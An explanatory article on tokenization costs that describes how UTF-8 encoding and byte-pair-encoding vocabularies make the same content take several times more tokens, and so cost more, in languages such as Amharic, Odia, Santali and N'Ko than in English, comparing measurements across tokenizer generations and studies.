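# Why prompting a large language model costs more in low-resource languages

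## How text is cut into tokens and billed

A short summary of a news article from a commercial language model can cost several times as much in Amharic, an Ethiopian language with its own script, as in English. In *Do All Languages Cost the Same?*, Ahia, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo summarize articles and spent up to four times as much on Amharic as on English, counting both prompt and reply. OpenAI charged the same rate per token for every language, so the difference came from the number of tokens. The articles were not translations of one another, so differences in length may account for some of the gap, and the model is now old.

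A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text as tokens rather than directly as letters or words. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens, each of which is an entry in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model takes in the numbers of those entries and produces its reply as numbers too, one token at a time, and the tokenizer turns them back into readable text. Ahia and colleagues point out that there is no universal definition of a token, and each developer picks one. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a single character or, because of how computers store text, a fraction of a character in some scripts.

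### Characters as bytes

Computers store text as bytes. A byte is eight binary digits, enough for 256 different values, while Unicode, the international catalogue of characters, has room for more than a million. Many characters therefore need several bytes. Nearly all web pages follow one rule for this, UTF-8, which Ken Thompson devised in 1992 and which Yergeau (2003), in *UTF-8, a transformation format of ISO 10646*, set down as an internet standard. The number of bytes depends on the character's place in the catalogue:

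| Bytes per character | Character numbers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 127 | unaccented Latin letters, digits, common punctuation |
| 2 | 128 to 2,047 | most accented Latin letters, Greek, Cyrillic, Hebrew, Arabic |
| 3 | 2,048 to 65,535 | Devanagari, Bengali, Ethiopic, most Chinese, Japanese and Korean |
| 4 | 65,536 and above | emoji, rarer Chinese characters |

The one-byte row holds the characters of ASCII, the American code that most software already used, so plain English files were valid UTF-8 from the start. In longer sequences, the opening bits of the first byte indicate how many bytes the character has, and every later byte begins with the bits 10. A three-byte character therefore has only 16 of its 24 bits left for the number that identifies it.

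The Amharic greeting ሰላም (*selam*) takes nine bytes in UTF-8, three for each character, while the same word in Latin letters takes five. Users pay by the token, though, not by the byte. Before the model runs, the tokenizer groups bytes into tokens, and it forms much larger groups for some text than for other text.

### Building a vocabulary by merging pairs

If every word were a token, the list of tokens would be enormous and would still lack some names and new words. If every byte were a token, the list would have only 256 entries, but every text would become a very long sequence of tokens. Most current tokenizers use a method between these extremes called byte-pair encoding (BPE), which began in 1994 as a way to compress data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it for translation systems, whose vocabularies of 30,000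 to 50,000 words left out many names and most long German compounds.

Sennrich and colleagues started from characters. A model meant to handle every script would then need more than 130,000 vocabulary entries for the characters alone. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI proposed starting from the 256 byte values instead, and byte-level BPE has since become standard.

To illustrate the method, Sennrich and colleagues used a toy corpus of four words with made-up frequencies: *low* 5 times, *lower* 2 times, *newest* 6 times and *widest* 3 times. The example here adds one occurrence of ሰላም and omits the end-of-word mark that they attached to each word.

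1. Put the 256 single bytes in the vocabulary and write each word as a string of bytes. For the English words this means a string of letters, since each letter is one byte.
2. Count every pair of neighbours inside the words, weighted by how often each word occurs. The pair *e*, *s* occurs 9 times, 6 in *newest* and 3 in *widest*. The pair *l*, *o* occurs 7 times. The pair E1, 88 occurs 3 times, all of them in ሰላም.
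3. Join the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, and add that token to the vocabulary. If two pairs tie, take the one that came up first.
4. Count again and repeat until the vocabulary reaches the size that the developer chose.

The first seven rounds go like this:

| Round | Pair joined | Count | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | l + o | 7 | lo |
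| 4 | lo + w | 7 | low |
| 5 | n + e | 6 | ne |
| 6 | ne + w | 6 | new |
| 7 | new + est | 6 | newest |

Suppose the developer stops here, at 263 entries. *Low* and *newest* are now one token each because their pairs were repeatedly the most frequent. *Lower*, a rarer word, takes three tokens (*low*, *e*, *r*), and *widest* takes four (*w*, *i*, *d*, *est*). ሰላም still takes nine tokens, one for each byte. Six more rounds would also turn *lower* and *widest* into single tokens. One of those rounds would join E1 and 88, the first two bytes of every character in ሰላም, reducing the Amharic word to six tokens, which is still two per letter.

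After this the list stays fixed. To handle new text, the tokenizer splits it into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. *Slowest* never occurred in the toy corpus, but the seven merges above turn it into *s*, *low* and *est*. Text in a script that the corpus lacked would stay as bytes. Because the tokenizer starts from bytes, it can represent any input, but some inputs become very long sequences of tokens.

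Real vocabularies work the same way with far more merges. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, by researchers at the Mumbai company Havon AI, lists 100,277 entries for GPT-4's tokenizer, 200,019 for GPT-4o's and 262,144 for the two largest models from India's Sarvam AI. One list serves every language the model handles. Even a list of 100,000 entries can leave text in a major script split into nearly single characters. Arimbur and colleagues found that Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, averages about one character per token on GPT-4's tokenizer. English text averages about four, according to a rough estimate in Anthropic's *Pricing*.

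### What the customer pays for

Businesses and programmers use commercial models through an API, which lets their software send a request and receive a reply. Providers charge one rate for the tokens in the request (input) and another for those in the reply (output). According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. OpenAI's *Pricing* listed GPT-6 Astra at $10 and $50 in September 2026. Across OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-6 models, an output token cost between five and eight times as much as an input token at the standard rates for shorter prompts.

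The split between input and output tokens affects the size of a bill. On Claude Fable 5.2, a 1,000-token prompt with a 500-token reply costs 2.8 cents, of which 2 cents is for the reply. Many current models also generate intermediate reasoning before they answer. Providers normally charge for these reasoning tokens as output, so a one-line answer can cost much more than its length suggests.

The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokenizer, even in English. Anthropic warns that the tokenizer it introduced with Claude Opus 4.7 may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text than its earlier ones, and Claude Haiku 5.5 also needs more tokens than its predecessor. The same paragraph can therefore cost different amounts on two models with identical price lists. Token counts also affect users who pay nothing. Ahia and colleagues noted that most services in 2023 offered free tiers with a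 small token allowance, and a language that takes more tokens would use up that allowance sooner.

### The same text, sent again

People usually get a model to do a task through in-context prompting, which means describing the task in the prompt, often with a few worked examples. A shop that wants to sort customer messages into complaints and questions might write two lines of instructions, add five old messages with their correct labels, and put the new message at the end. This does not change the model's parameters, the numbers fixed by training, so the software has to send the instructions and examples again with each new message, and the shop pays for them each time.

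OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request as independent and "stateless", which means that the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. A chat program appears to remember a conversation because it includes the earlier messages in every new request. A developer can also let OpenAI's servers attach them, but OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens as input.

Resending the conversation with every call adds up quickly. In a chat where every user message is 100 tokens long and every reply is 200, the first call has 100 input tokens, the second has 400 (the old message, the old reply and the new message), and the tenth has 2,800. Over ten exchanges, the user types 1,000 tokens but pays for 14,500 input tokens, not counting any instructions or examples.

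Providers reduce the cost of resending text through prompt caching. They store the processed form of a prompt's opening part and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. Anthropic usually charges a tenth of the normal input price for stored text, and less on some models, but storing it costs 25% more than the normal price for five minutes or double for an hour. OpenAI's rate for GPT-6 Astra is also a tenth. The discount lowers the price of each repeated token but not the number of tokens. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* also describes message threads, a test feature since November 2026 in which Anthropic's servers hold the conversation and the customer's software sends only the new messages. A thread lapses five minutes after its last request. Anthropic says threads shorten requests and speed up replies, but doesn't mention a lower price.

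Prompt, reply and reasoning tokens must all fit into the context window, the largest number of tokens a model can handle in one request. When Ahia and colleagues ran their tests, gpt-3.5-turbo had a window of 4,096 tokens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 128,000 for output. Because the limit is counted in tokens, the number of pages that fit depends on the language.

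### What "low-resource" means

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for a model to train on. There is no agreed threshold, and commercial developers mostly do not publish their training data, so researchers use proxies. Ahia and colleagues, for instance, ranked languages by their share of CC100, a large public collection of web text, assuming that OpenAI's training data had similar proportions.

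Whether a language is low-resource does not depend on how many people speak it. CLEAR Global, a non-profit that works on language barriers, says hundreds of millions of people in West and Central Africa speak languages that barely exist in digital form. It reports that no translation tool works reliably in Fulfulde, Lingala or Dioula. Amharic has more than 58 million speakers according to AMHTokenizer's *amharic tokenizer* (2025), but this is the page of a small volunteer project, so the figure is best treated as rough. Icelandic has well under a million speakers but a good deal of online text for its size.

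National income is also an unreliable guide to how much digital text a language has. The Sámi languages of Norway, Sweden and Finland have very little, although those countries are rich, while Hindi, the most widely spoken language in much poorer India, has far more.

A language is low-resource because little text exists in it, whatever its script. Japanese and Russian, which don't use the Latin alphabet, have enormous amounts of text online. Mizo, a language of north-east India, uses the Latin alphabet but has little web text. Arimbur and colleagues found that it needs roughly twice as many tokens as English on all nine tokenizers they measured. Script also affects token counts, sometimes more than the amount of text does. Ahia and colleagues found that on ChatGPT's 2023 tokenizer, low-resource languages in Latin letters tended to need fewer tokens than languages with more text but another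 script.

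## How many more tokens the same content needs

Part of the gap that Ahia and colleagues found between Amharic and English may have come from the articles, which were not the same in both languages. Researchers who want to isolate the tokenizer's share hold the content constant. They take the same sentences in two languages, run both versions through the same tokenizer, and divide one total by the other. The result is the token premium:

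> token premium of language L = total tokens of the sentences in L ÷ total tokens of the same sentences in English

With o200k_base, the tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o, sentences in a widely used test set average 26.09 tokens in English and about 41 in Hindi. The ratio is 1.57, which Arimbur and colleagues report as the premium for Hindi. At the same price per token, the Hindi text costs 57% more. Some authors call this ratio a parity ratio, a token tax or a tokenizer tax.

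The token ratio between two languages has to be calculated from total token counts, because averaging the ratios of individual texts gives a three-word phrase as much weight as a paragraph. Suppose a short phrase takes 4 tokens in English and 12 in another language, and a long sentence takes 40 and 60. The ratios are 3 and 1.5, which average 2.25, but the customer pays for 72 tokens instead of 44, or 1.64 times as many.

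Fertility, characters per token and vocabulary size are related to the premium but do not measure it. Fertility is the number of tokens per word, and languages use different numbers of words for the same content. Characters per token measures the length of the pieces but ignores differences in the length of the text and in how much each character conveys. Vocabulary size is the number of entries in the tokenizer's list. DeepSeek-V3 and Mistral-Nemo have vocabularies of almost the same size, 128,815 and 131,072 entries, yet Arimbur and colleagues found a Marathi premium of 3.00 on DeepSeek-V3 and 2.14 on Mistral-Nemo. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* describes about 7,000 single-language tokenizers covering 97 languages. Their premiums varied widely even at equal vocabulary size and with equal amounts of data.

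### Where the matching sentences come from

Most recent measurements use the parallel corpus FLORES-200 or a set derived from it. A parallel corpus contains the same sentences in many languages, so a difference in topic can't explain a difference in token counts. FLORES-200 has 2,009 sentences from Wikinews, Wikivoyage and Wikibooks, which professional translators put into about 200 languages.

Translation also affects length, though, because a translator may follow the source wording closely or add words to explain something unfamiliar. Arimbur and colleagues note that for several FLORES-200 languages, translators worked from Spanish, French, Russian or Modern Standard Arabic instead of English, and that the documentation doesn't list which languages these are. For those languages, the premium includes whatever the intermediate translation added or dropped.

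The sentences are also more formal than most of what people type into a chatbot. Arimbur and colleagues left out a conversational corpus for 22 Indian languages because it required a login, so they measured the Hindi and Marathi premiums on formal prose. But they tested informal text in Hinglish, which is Hindi typed in Latin letters and often mixed with English. On 13,732 social media posts with human English translations, the premium on o200k_base was 1.28. Some of that premium comes from the wording, because the posts contain 8% more words than their translations.

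Within formal text, genre seems to make a small difference. In *The Nordic token tax*, Silfverström (2026) ran FLORES-200 and NTREX-128, a set of about 2,000 news sentences, through current models. Across the leading models, Swedish took 32% to 68% more tokens than English on FLORES-200 and 29% to 64% more on the news sentences.

### India's languages on nine tokenizers

The first broad measurements date from 2023. Ahia and colleagues compared 22 languages, and Petrov and colleagues found that the same text can take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. At the World Bank, Solatorio, Vicente and colleagues (2024) combined FLORES-200 with national income data and found that OpenAI's GPT models cost more for speakers of languages in low-income and lower-middle-income countries. These studies describe the tokenizers of their time, which OpenAI and several of its competitors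 have since changed.

Arimbur and colleagues repeated the exercise in November 2026 for every Indian language in FLORES-200. Kashmiri appears in two scripts, which makes 25 language and script pairs. They encoded each sentence separately with nine public tokenizers, leaving out the tokens that mark chat turns. The table shows some of their premiums, with the median of all 25 in the last row.

| Language | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-Nemo | GPT-4o (o200k_base) | Sarvam-1 | Sarvam-30B |
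|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.79 | 1.57 | 1.14 | 1.31 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 2.37 | 1.76 | 1.66 | 7.41 | 1.53 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 2.03 | 1.95 | 1.72 | 1.11 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 3.00 | 2.14 | 1.82 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Malayalam | 8.94 | 4.41 | 2.56 | 1.95 | 1.35 | 1.62 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 4.48 | 2.94 | 2.62 | 1.25 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 12.93 | 5.01 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
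| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 12.45 | 13.72 | 11.78 | 1.81 |
| Median | 4.98 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.82 | 1.38 | 1.53 |

Recalculating the premiums on 1,000 new samples drawn from the same sentences changed them by no more than 0.13 in either direction. This test measures the effect of chance in the selection of sentences, but not the effect of a poor translation or a different kind of text.

On o200k_base, every Indian language needs more tokens than English for the same content. Hindi comes closest to parity, and 17 of the 25 languages need less than twice as many tokens as English. The median ratio is 1.82, but Santali, written in the Ol Chiki script, has a ratio of 13.72, and Odia needs almost three times as many tokens as Bengali. Mistral-Nemo has a median of 2.26, but its ratios for Odia and Santali are both above 12. A company that picked a model by its median could therefore pick one of the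 worst available for Odia.

Sarvam-1 shows a different problem, because its high English token count makes all its premiums smaller. It needs 17% more tokens than o200k_base for the same English sentences. Measured against its own English count, it has the lowest premium of the nine tokenizers on 17 of the 25 pairs. Arimbur and colleagues corrected for this by dividing every tokenizer's count by the English count of o200k_base. This raises Sarvam-1's Marathi figure from 1.07 to 1.25 and its Hindi figure from 1.14 to 1.33, the same as Sarvam-30B's. Sarvam-1 stays slightly ahead of Sarvam-30B on seven languages, ties on Hindi and falls behind on the other 17 pairs.

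Both calculations are valid. Dividing by a tokenizer's own English count shows how much more a Marathi speaker pays than an English speaker on the same model, but a tokenizer that is equally inefficient in both languages would have a premium of 1. Dividing by a common English count shows how compactly the tokenizer encodes Marathi, which is more useful for choosing between models.

### Counting by the word

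*The Tokenizer Tax Across 24 European Languages* (Ovcharov, 2026) measured tokens per word in English and 24 other languages on six tokenizers, using SIB-200, a set of short texts that reuses FLORES sentences. Averaged across the tokenizers, English took 1.23 tokens per word, Spanish 1.46, German 1.76, Polish 2.25, Ukrainian 2.66, Greek 3.09 and Maltese 3.10. The counts varied widely between tokenizers. Greek took 2.29 tokens per word on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick and 5.73 on Alibaba's Qwen3.

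Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, measured 20 African languages, 19 of them on FLORES sentences with 11 tokenizers, and Nigerian Pidgin on a collection of news texts. Somide divided each language's tokens per word by the English figure and called the result the premium. A selection:

| Language | GPT-4 (cl100k_base) | GPT-5 (o200k_base) | Llama 4 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.74 | 1.35 | 1.51 | 1.51 |
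| Yoruba | 2.55 | 1.85 | 2.15 | 2.07 |
| Amharic | 9.68 | 7.36 | 3.05 | 2.47 |
| N'Ko | 8.82 | 8.92 | 8.86 | 8.73 |

Hausa and Yoruba use Latin letters, Amharic uses the Ethiopic script, and N'Ko is a West African alphabet. The median token ratio on o200k_base was 1.88. In the FLORES test, no language had a ratio below 1.29 on any tokenizer. On the news texts, Nigerian Pidgin, whose vocabulary comes largely from English, had a ratio of 1.03.

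Ratios like these equal the cost ratio only if both languages use the same number of words for the same content. The total number of tokens in a text is the tokens per word multiplied by the number of words, so the true premium is the product of two ratios:

> token premium = (tokens per word in L ÷ tokens per word in English) × (words in L ÷ words in English)

Somide's cost model assumes that the second ratio is 1. It charges every language for 1,000 words, multiplied by its tokens per word. Somide argues that parallel text carries the same meaning in every language, so the cost differences must come from the tokenizer. That would be right for total token counts, but tokens per word also depends on how many words each language uses, and the same meaning can take 1,000 words in English and 700 in another language.

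Comparing tokens per word overstates how many more tokens Finnish needs, because Finnish often packs into one word what English spreads over several. Across the six tokenizers Ovcharov tested, the lowest Finnish figure was 2.61 tokens per word and the highest English figure was 1.25, so the Finnish-to-English ratio was at least 2.09 on each. One of the six was DeepSeek-V3's. Arimbur and colleagues found that DeepSeek V4 Pro still has the same vocabulary and merges, and Silfverström measured a Finnish premium of 1.87 on V4 Pro over whole FLORES sentences. The per-word ratio therefore overstates the Finnish premium on that tokenizer by more than a tenth, and probably by a good deal more, since 2.09 is the lowest value the ratio could have.

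Zulu should behave like Finnish because it attaches markers for subject, object and tense to the verb, so a single word can translate a short English sentence. Somide found 2.75 Zulu tokens per word on o200k_base, 2.26 times the English figure, but sometimes presents 2.75 as the premium. If a Zulu translation had, hypothetically, 30% fewer words than the English original, the true premium would be 2.26 × 0.7, or 1.58. Zulu might then cost less than Yoruba, although Somide ranks it as much more expensive.

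Yoruba, by contrast, tends to use many short, separate words, so a ratio per word should understate its cost. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) found a Yoruba premium of 2.37 on the same o200k_base tokenizer, compared with Somide's 1.85. It compared whole texts, so its figure includes differences in word count. Word count would explain the whole gap if Yoruba needed 28% more words than English for the same content.

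The two studies differ in other ways too. Roy and colleagues used 120 short items from beginners' Python lessons, ranging from error messages to longer explanations. They averaged the ratios of the individual items instead of dividing totals, and they used machine-translated Yoruba text that they checked only for obvious failures. Results for Indian languages give a sense of how much those choices matter. On o200k_base, Roy and colleagues report ratios of 1.72 for Hindi, 2.09 for Tamil and 1.56 for Bengali. Arimbur and colleagues, who divided totals over FLORES sentences, report 1.57, 1.98 and 1.72. The two sets differ by up to about a tenth, and neither is consistently higher. Changing the text had a similar effect on Yoruba in Somide's own data, where the ratio per word rose from 1.85 on FLORES to 2.05 on news. The rest of the difference between the two Yoruba results plausibly comes from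 the word count, though a poor translation could also have lengthened the Yoruba.

The tutoring items have another source of error, which makes the token premium look smaller. Roy and colleagues kept error names and code in English in every translation, as programming teachers usually do, and those parts take about the same number of tokens in any language. For the short Bengali phrases, the premium was 1.65 over all items and 2.11 over those mostly in Bengali script. For the longer explanations, the same restriction raised it from 1.50 to 1.79, which is close to the 1.72 that Arimbur and colleagues found for ordinary Bengali prose.

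This criticism affects Somide's figures for Ethiopic text less than those for Zulu, because the gap is much larger than any likely difference in word count. *Inherited Weights* (Camara, 2026) separately measured token counts for 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 31 languages. Amharic needed 10 times as many tokens as English on older tokenizers and 6.8 times as many on the newest commercial one, near Somide's 9.68 and 7.36.

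### The highest premium in a study

The headline ratios range from about 9 to 17, and much of that variation comes from which languages each study includes. Somide's maximum on o200k_base is 8.92, for N'Ko. Arimbur and colleagues found 13.72 on the same tokenizer because their list includes Santali. The Universal Declaration study covers African and Indian scripts in less depth but includes Indigenous South American languages, for which Camara reports ratios of 1.6 to 2.7 on tokenizers made for worldwide use.

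The widest recent survey appeared in September 2026, from a research coalition on language equity in AI. The coalition tested 200 languages, according to IT之家's *新研究称AI模型使用成本受不同语种影响，Token消耗量最高可相差17倍* (2026), a Chinese technology news report based on an article in the magazine Rest of World. On one model, the language that used the most tokens needed up to 17 times as many as the one that used the fewest. Press accounts disagree about the gap among the 20 most common languages on the internet, which IT之家 puts at 1.5 to 5 times, apparently depending on the model. Both figures compare the highest count with the lowest, so neither necessarily shows how many more tokens a language needs than English.

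Selection rules can also exclude difficult cases. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tests more than 50 models on grammar and translation in 30 languages, with tokenizer efficiency as a supplementary measure. Its languages range from English to Fijian and Dzongkha, the last two of which each account for about 0.0001% of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web. But it includes only languages with a settled written standard and no unresolved dispute over scripts, which excludes Kurdish, with its two standards and two alphabets. This rule is sensible for a grammar test, which needs a correct answer, but it removes the languages for which a single token-count figure is least adequate. Kashmiri, for instance, has a premium of 2.20 on o200k_base in Devanagari and 2.58 in Arabic script.

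Some tokenizers also produce misleadingly low token counts for a language because they discard part of the text. They insert an "unknown" token for a character outside their vocabulary, and a single such token can replace a whole word, so the model never receives that word. Camara corrected for this before computing premiums. Byte-level tokenizers such as OpenAI's can't lose text in this way.

### What changed between generations

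OpenAI's move from cl100k_base, used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, to o200k_base roughly doubled the vocabulary and cut the token premium for most Indian languages by more than half. The average Hindi sentence in FLORES-200 went from about 126 tokens to 41. Malayalam fell from 8.94 to 1.95 times the English token count, and Kannada from 8.87 to 1.98. Mizo, which is written in Latin letters, fell only from 1.96 to 1.81.

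Santali's premium rose slightly, from 12.76 to 13.72. The average Santali sentence also went from roughly 336 tokens to 358, so the increase isn't an effect of English needing fewer tokens. N'Ko's premium barely changed, at 8.82 on cl100k_base and 8.92 on o200k_base by Somide's measure. Odia's fell from 12.48 to 5.01, which is still higher than Hindi's was on the old tokenizer. The median Indian premium dropped from 4.98 to 1.82, but Santali's went from less than 3 times Hindi's to almost 9 times.

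Other developers' tokenizers improved at different times and by different amounts. Somide calculated an average ratio of 3.27 for African languages on Llama 3.1 and 2.46 on Llama 4. Nearly all of the gain was in Ethiopic script, where the ratio fell from 9.26 to 3.24, while the ratio for Latin-script languages fell only from 2.22 to 2.00. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest overall average, at 2.38. For Latin-script languages alone, BLOOM (1.77) and o200k_base (1.79) did better than Gemma 4 (1.99), so the best tokenizer for a Swahili service would differ from the best one for an Amharic service.

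Between Sarvam-1 and Sarvam-30B, Sarvam AI's tokenizers improved on Santali (from 11.78 to 1.81) and Urdu (from 7.41 to 1.53) but got worse on Marathi (from 1.07 to 1.39). Sarvam-30B scores 2.50 or lower on every Indian language that Arimbur and colleagues tested, and no other developer's tokenizer in their comparison does.

A new model does not always come with a new tokenizer. Arimbur and colleagues compared the tokenizer files component by component and found that DeepSeek's V4 models tokenize plain text exactly as V3 does. OpenAI's software library assigns GPT-5 to o200k_base, the tokenizer of GPT-4o. An Odia sentence therefore takes as many tokens in V4 as in V3, and as many in GPT-5 as in GPT-4o.

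### Current models and closed tokenizers

OpenAI, DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral publish tokenizers that anyone can run on any text. Anthropic and Google do not publish the tokenizers for Claude and Gemini, but their services return the number of tokens in a text. Researchers can use these counts to calculate a premium, but they cannot see where the tokenizer cut a word or which scripts its vocabulary covers. Arimbur and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini, and Somide included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash only as spot checks.

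Token counts from a provider's service may include a few formatting tokens around each message, which pull the premium towards 1. If a service added 10 tokens to a 26-token English sentence and to its 41-token Hindi translation, the ratio would fall from about 1.58 to 1.42. Ovcharov avoided most of this effect by joining the texts into blocks of about 6,000 characters before sending them. For three open models, the counts from the service and from the public tokenizer then differed by less than 2%.

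Silfverström, a co-founder of the Swedish company Klang, published the most recent counts in November 2026. They cover the flagship models of nine developers as of 1 November, on FLORES-200:

| Model | Swedish | Norwegian | Danish | Finnish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1.34 | 1.37 | 1.42 | 1.61 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.43 | 1.59 |
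| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.39 | 1.56 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 1.37 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.62 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1.41 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.69 |
| GLM-5.3 | 1.49 | 1.51 | 1.56 | 1.83 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.55 | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.87 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1.68 | 1.66 | 1.73 | 2.00 |

These are wealthy countries with a lot of text online, yet every model needs over 30% more tokens for their languages than for English. The ranking of models also changes with the language. Claude Opus 5.5 has the lowest premium for Swedish, but five other models have lower premiums for Finnish.

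Claude's low Swedish figure, like Sarvam-1's Marathi figure, probably reflects a higher English token count rather than a saving for people who write in Swedish. In July 2026 *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT*, a blog post by Playcode, which sells an AI website builder, reported that Claude's newest tokenizer used about 1.4 times as many tokens as GPT-5's for English prose. If Opus 5.5 still has that tokenizer, a text that takes 100 tokens in English and 135 in Swedish on a GPT model would take about 140 in English on Claude and, at Claude's ratio of 1.32, about 185 in Swedish. The Claude counts are rough estimates because the 1.4 comes from one vendor's sample.

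The Nordic table doesn't show how many tokens low-resource languages need on the same models. For OpenAI's models there is indirect evidence. Arimbur and colleagues describe o200k_base as the tokenizer of GPT-4o and later OpenAI models, and Silfverström reports that GPT-6.1 has a vocabulary of about 200,000 entries, which is consistent with that. If GPT-6.1 does use o200k_base, Odia still takes five times as many tokens as English on it, and Santali nearly fourteen times. For Claude and Gemini, finding the figure for Odia or Amharic requires sending text to the service and reading the token count.

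## Why some languages need more tokens

A text's token count depends on how many characters it has, how many bytes each character takes, and how many bytes fit into each token. A language can differ from English in any of these, and the token premium is the product of the three differences:

> token premium = character ratio × bytes-per-character ratio × tokens-per-byte ratio

Each ratio divides the other language's figure by the English figure for the same content. Multiplying the three ratios gives the exact token ratio, because characters and bytes cancel out. The character ratio depends on the language, its spelling and the translator's choices. Bytes per character follow from UTF-8. Tokens per byte depend on the tokenizer, which the model developer chooses.

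### One sentence in English and Amharic

CLEAR Global compared translations of the sentence "People should benefit from AI, regardless of the language they speak." The English and Amharic versions break down like this:

| | English | Amharic | Amharic ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 69 | 46 | 0.67 |
| Bytes per character | 1.00 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Bytes | 69 | 114 | 1.65 |
| Tokens per byte | 0.19 | 0.68 | 3.63 |
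| Tokens | 13 | 78 | 6.00 |

The Amharic sentence has a third fewer characters than the English one but more bytes. Its total of 114 bytes is consistent with 34 three-byte Ethiopic characters and 12 one-byte characters.

Most of the sixfold gap comes from the tokenizer. The 13 English tokens are the sentence's eleven words, comma and full stop, averaging 5.3 bytes each. An Amharic token averages 1.5 bytes, or about half an Ethiopic character. This is only one sentence, but Camara's longer sample gave a similar ratio for Amharic.

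Length in characters explains little of the highest premiums. Shan, a language from Myanmar, was the wordiest that CLEAR Global examined, but its text was only 42% longer than English. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* cites a figure of 3.94 times as many bytes as English for Shan, and GPT-4's tokenizer needed up to 15 times as many tokens. Shan therefore had roughly 1.4 times as many characters as English, 2.8 times as many bytes per character and 3.8 times as many tokens per byte. These ratios are estimates because the figures come from different texts.

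A script that takes more bytes per character can make up for it by using fewer characters. Teklehaymanot and Nejdl (2025), in *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias*, ran about 1,000 FLORES-200 sentences in some 200 languages through GPT-4's tokenizer. Simplified Chinese averaged 56.8 tokens per sentence, close to the 50.2 average for Latin-script languages. Nearly every Chinese character takes three bytes, but one character often stands for a whole word or a large part of one. Text in the Myanmar script, which also takes three bytes per character, averaged 357.2 tokens per sentence.

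A byte-level tokenizer produces at most one token per byte, which limits the premium. For the Amharic sentence, the limit is 114 ÷ 13, or 8.8. With exactly one token per character, the premium would still be 46 ÷ 13, or 3.5. Getting well below that requires vocabulary entries that each cover several Amharic characters.

### How much of the vocabulary a language gets

An Amharic text has the same characters and bytes under any tokenizer, so any difference in token count between two tokenizers comes from tokens per byte alone. Somide counted 8.97 tokens per Amharic word on o200k_base and 3.04 on Google's Gemma 4. The premium relative to English fell from 7.36 to 2.47. Tigrinya, which shares the Ethiopic script, fell from 6.79 to 2.82. The usual objection to ratios per word is that languages differ in how many words they use, but this does not affect a comparison of tokenizers on the same text.

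The likely reason is the text Google used to build the vocabulary. If Amharic makes up a tiny part of the developer's corpus, frequent English pairs fill the vocabulary first. Somide infers that Gemma 4 has many Ethiopic entries. Llama 4 also does well, at 3.05, and Meta used ten times as much multilingual text for it as for Llama 3.

Vocabulary size alone does not predict the result:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary entries (approx.) | Amharic premium (per word) |
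|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 262,000 | 2.47 |
| Aya Expanse (Cohere) | 255,000 | 8.06 |
| BLOOM | 251,000 | 6.37 |
| o200k_base | 200,000 | 7.36 |
| Llama 4 | 200,000 | 3.05 |
| Qwen 3 | 152,000 | 5.16 |

Cohere designed Aya for many languages, yet it splits Amharic text into more than three times as many tokens as Gemma 4 does. Qwen 3 also uses fewer tokens for Amharic than Aya, although its vocabulary has 100,000 fewer entries.

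When a tokenizer's vocabulary has almost no entries for a script, it may split the text into single bytes, as seems to happen with N'Ko. Nine of the eleven tokenizers Somide tested, with vocabularies of 100,000 to 255,000 entries, produced between 10.86 and 10.87 tokens per N'Ko word. Their counts would probably differ more if each had learned its own N'Ko pieces. Splitting into single bytes would also explain the number, since an N'Ko letter takes two bytes, so a five-letter word and a space take eleven. Gemma 4, the best tokenizer for Amharic, produced only slightly fewer tokens per N'Ko word, at 10.73.

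Only Qwen 3 stands out, with 7.47 tokens per word. Somide reran it because an incomplete download had made the first run return zero tokens for every text. The new figure is plausible because Arimbur and colleagues found a drop of about the same proportion on Santali, another language with its own script, from a premium of 12.76 on GPT-4's tokenizer to 8.93 on the earlier Qwen2.5.

Bengali, Assamese and Odia are related languages from eastern India and Bangladesh. Their characters all take three bytes, but their premiums on o200k_base are 1.72, 2.00 and 5.01 respectively. Bengali and Assamese use nearly the same script, while Odia has its own. Although Assamese has far less text online than Bengali, the tokenizer can reuse pieces it learned from Bengali, but it has few that fit Odia. On Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, Odia's premium drops to 1.43, while that of Assamese stays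 about the same, at 2.01. Odia's premium on o200k_base therefore comes mainly from the tokenizer's vocabulary rather than the language itself.

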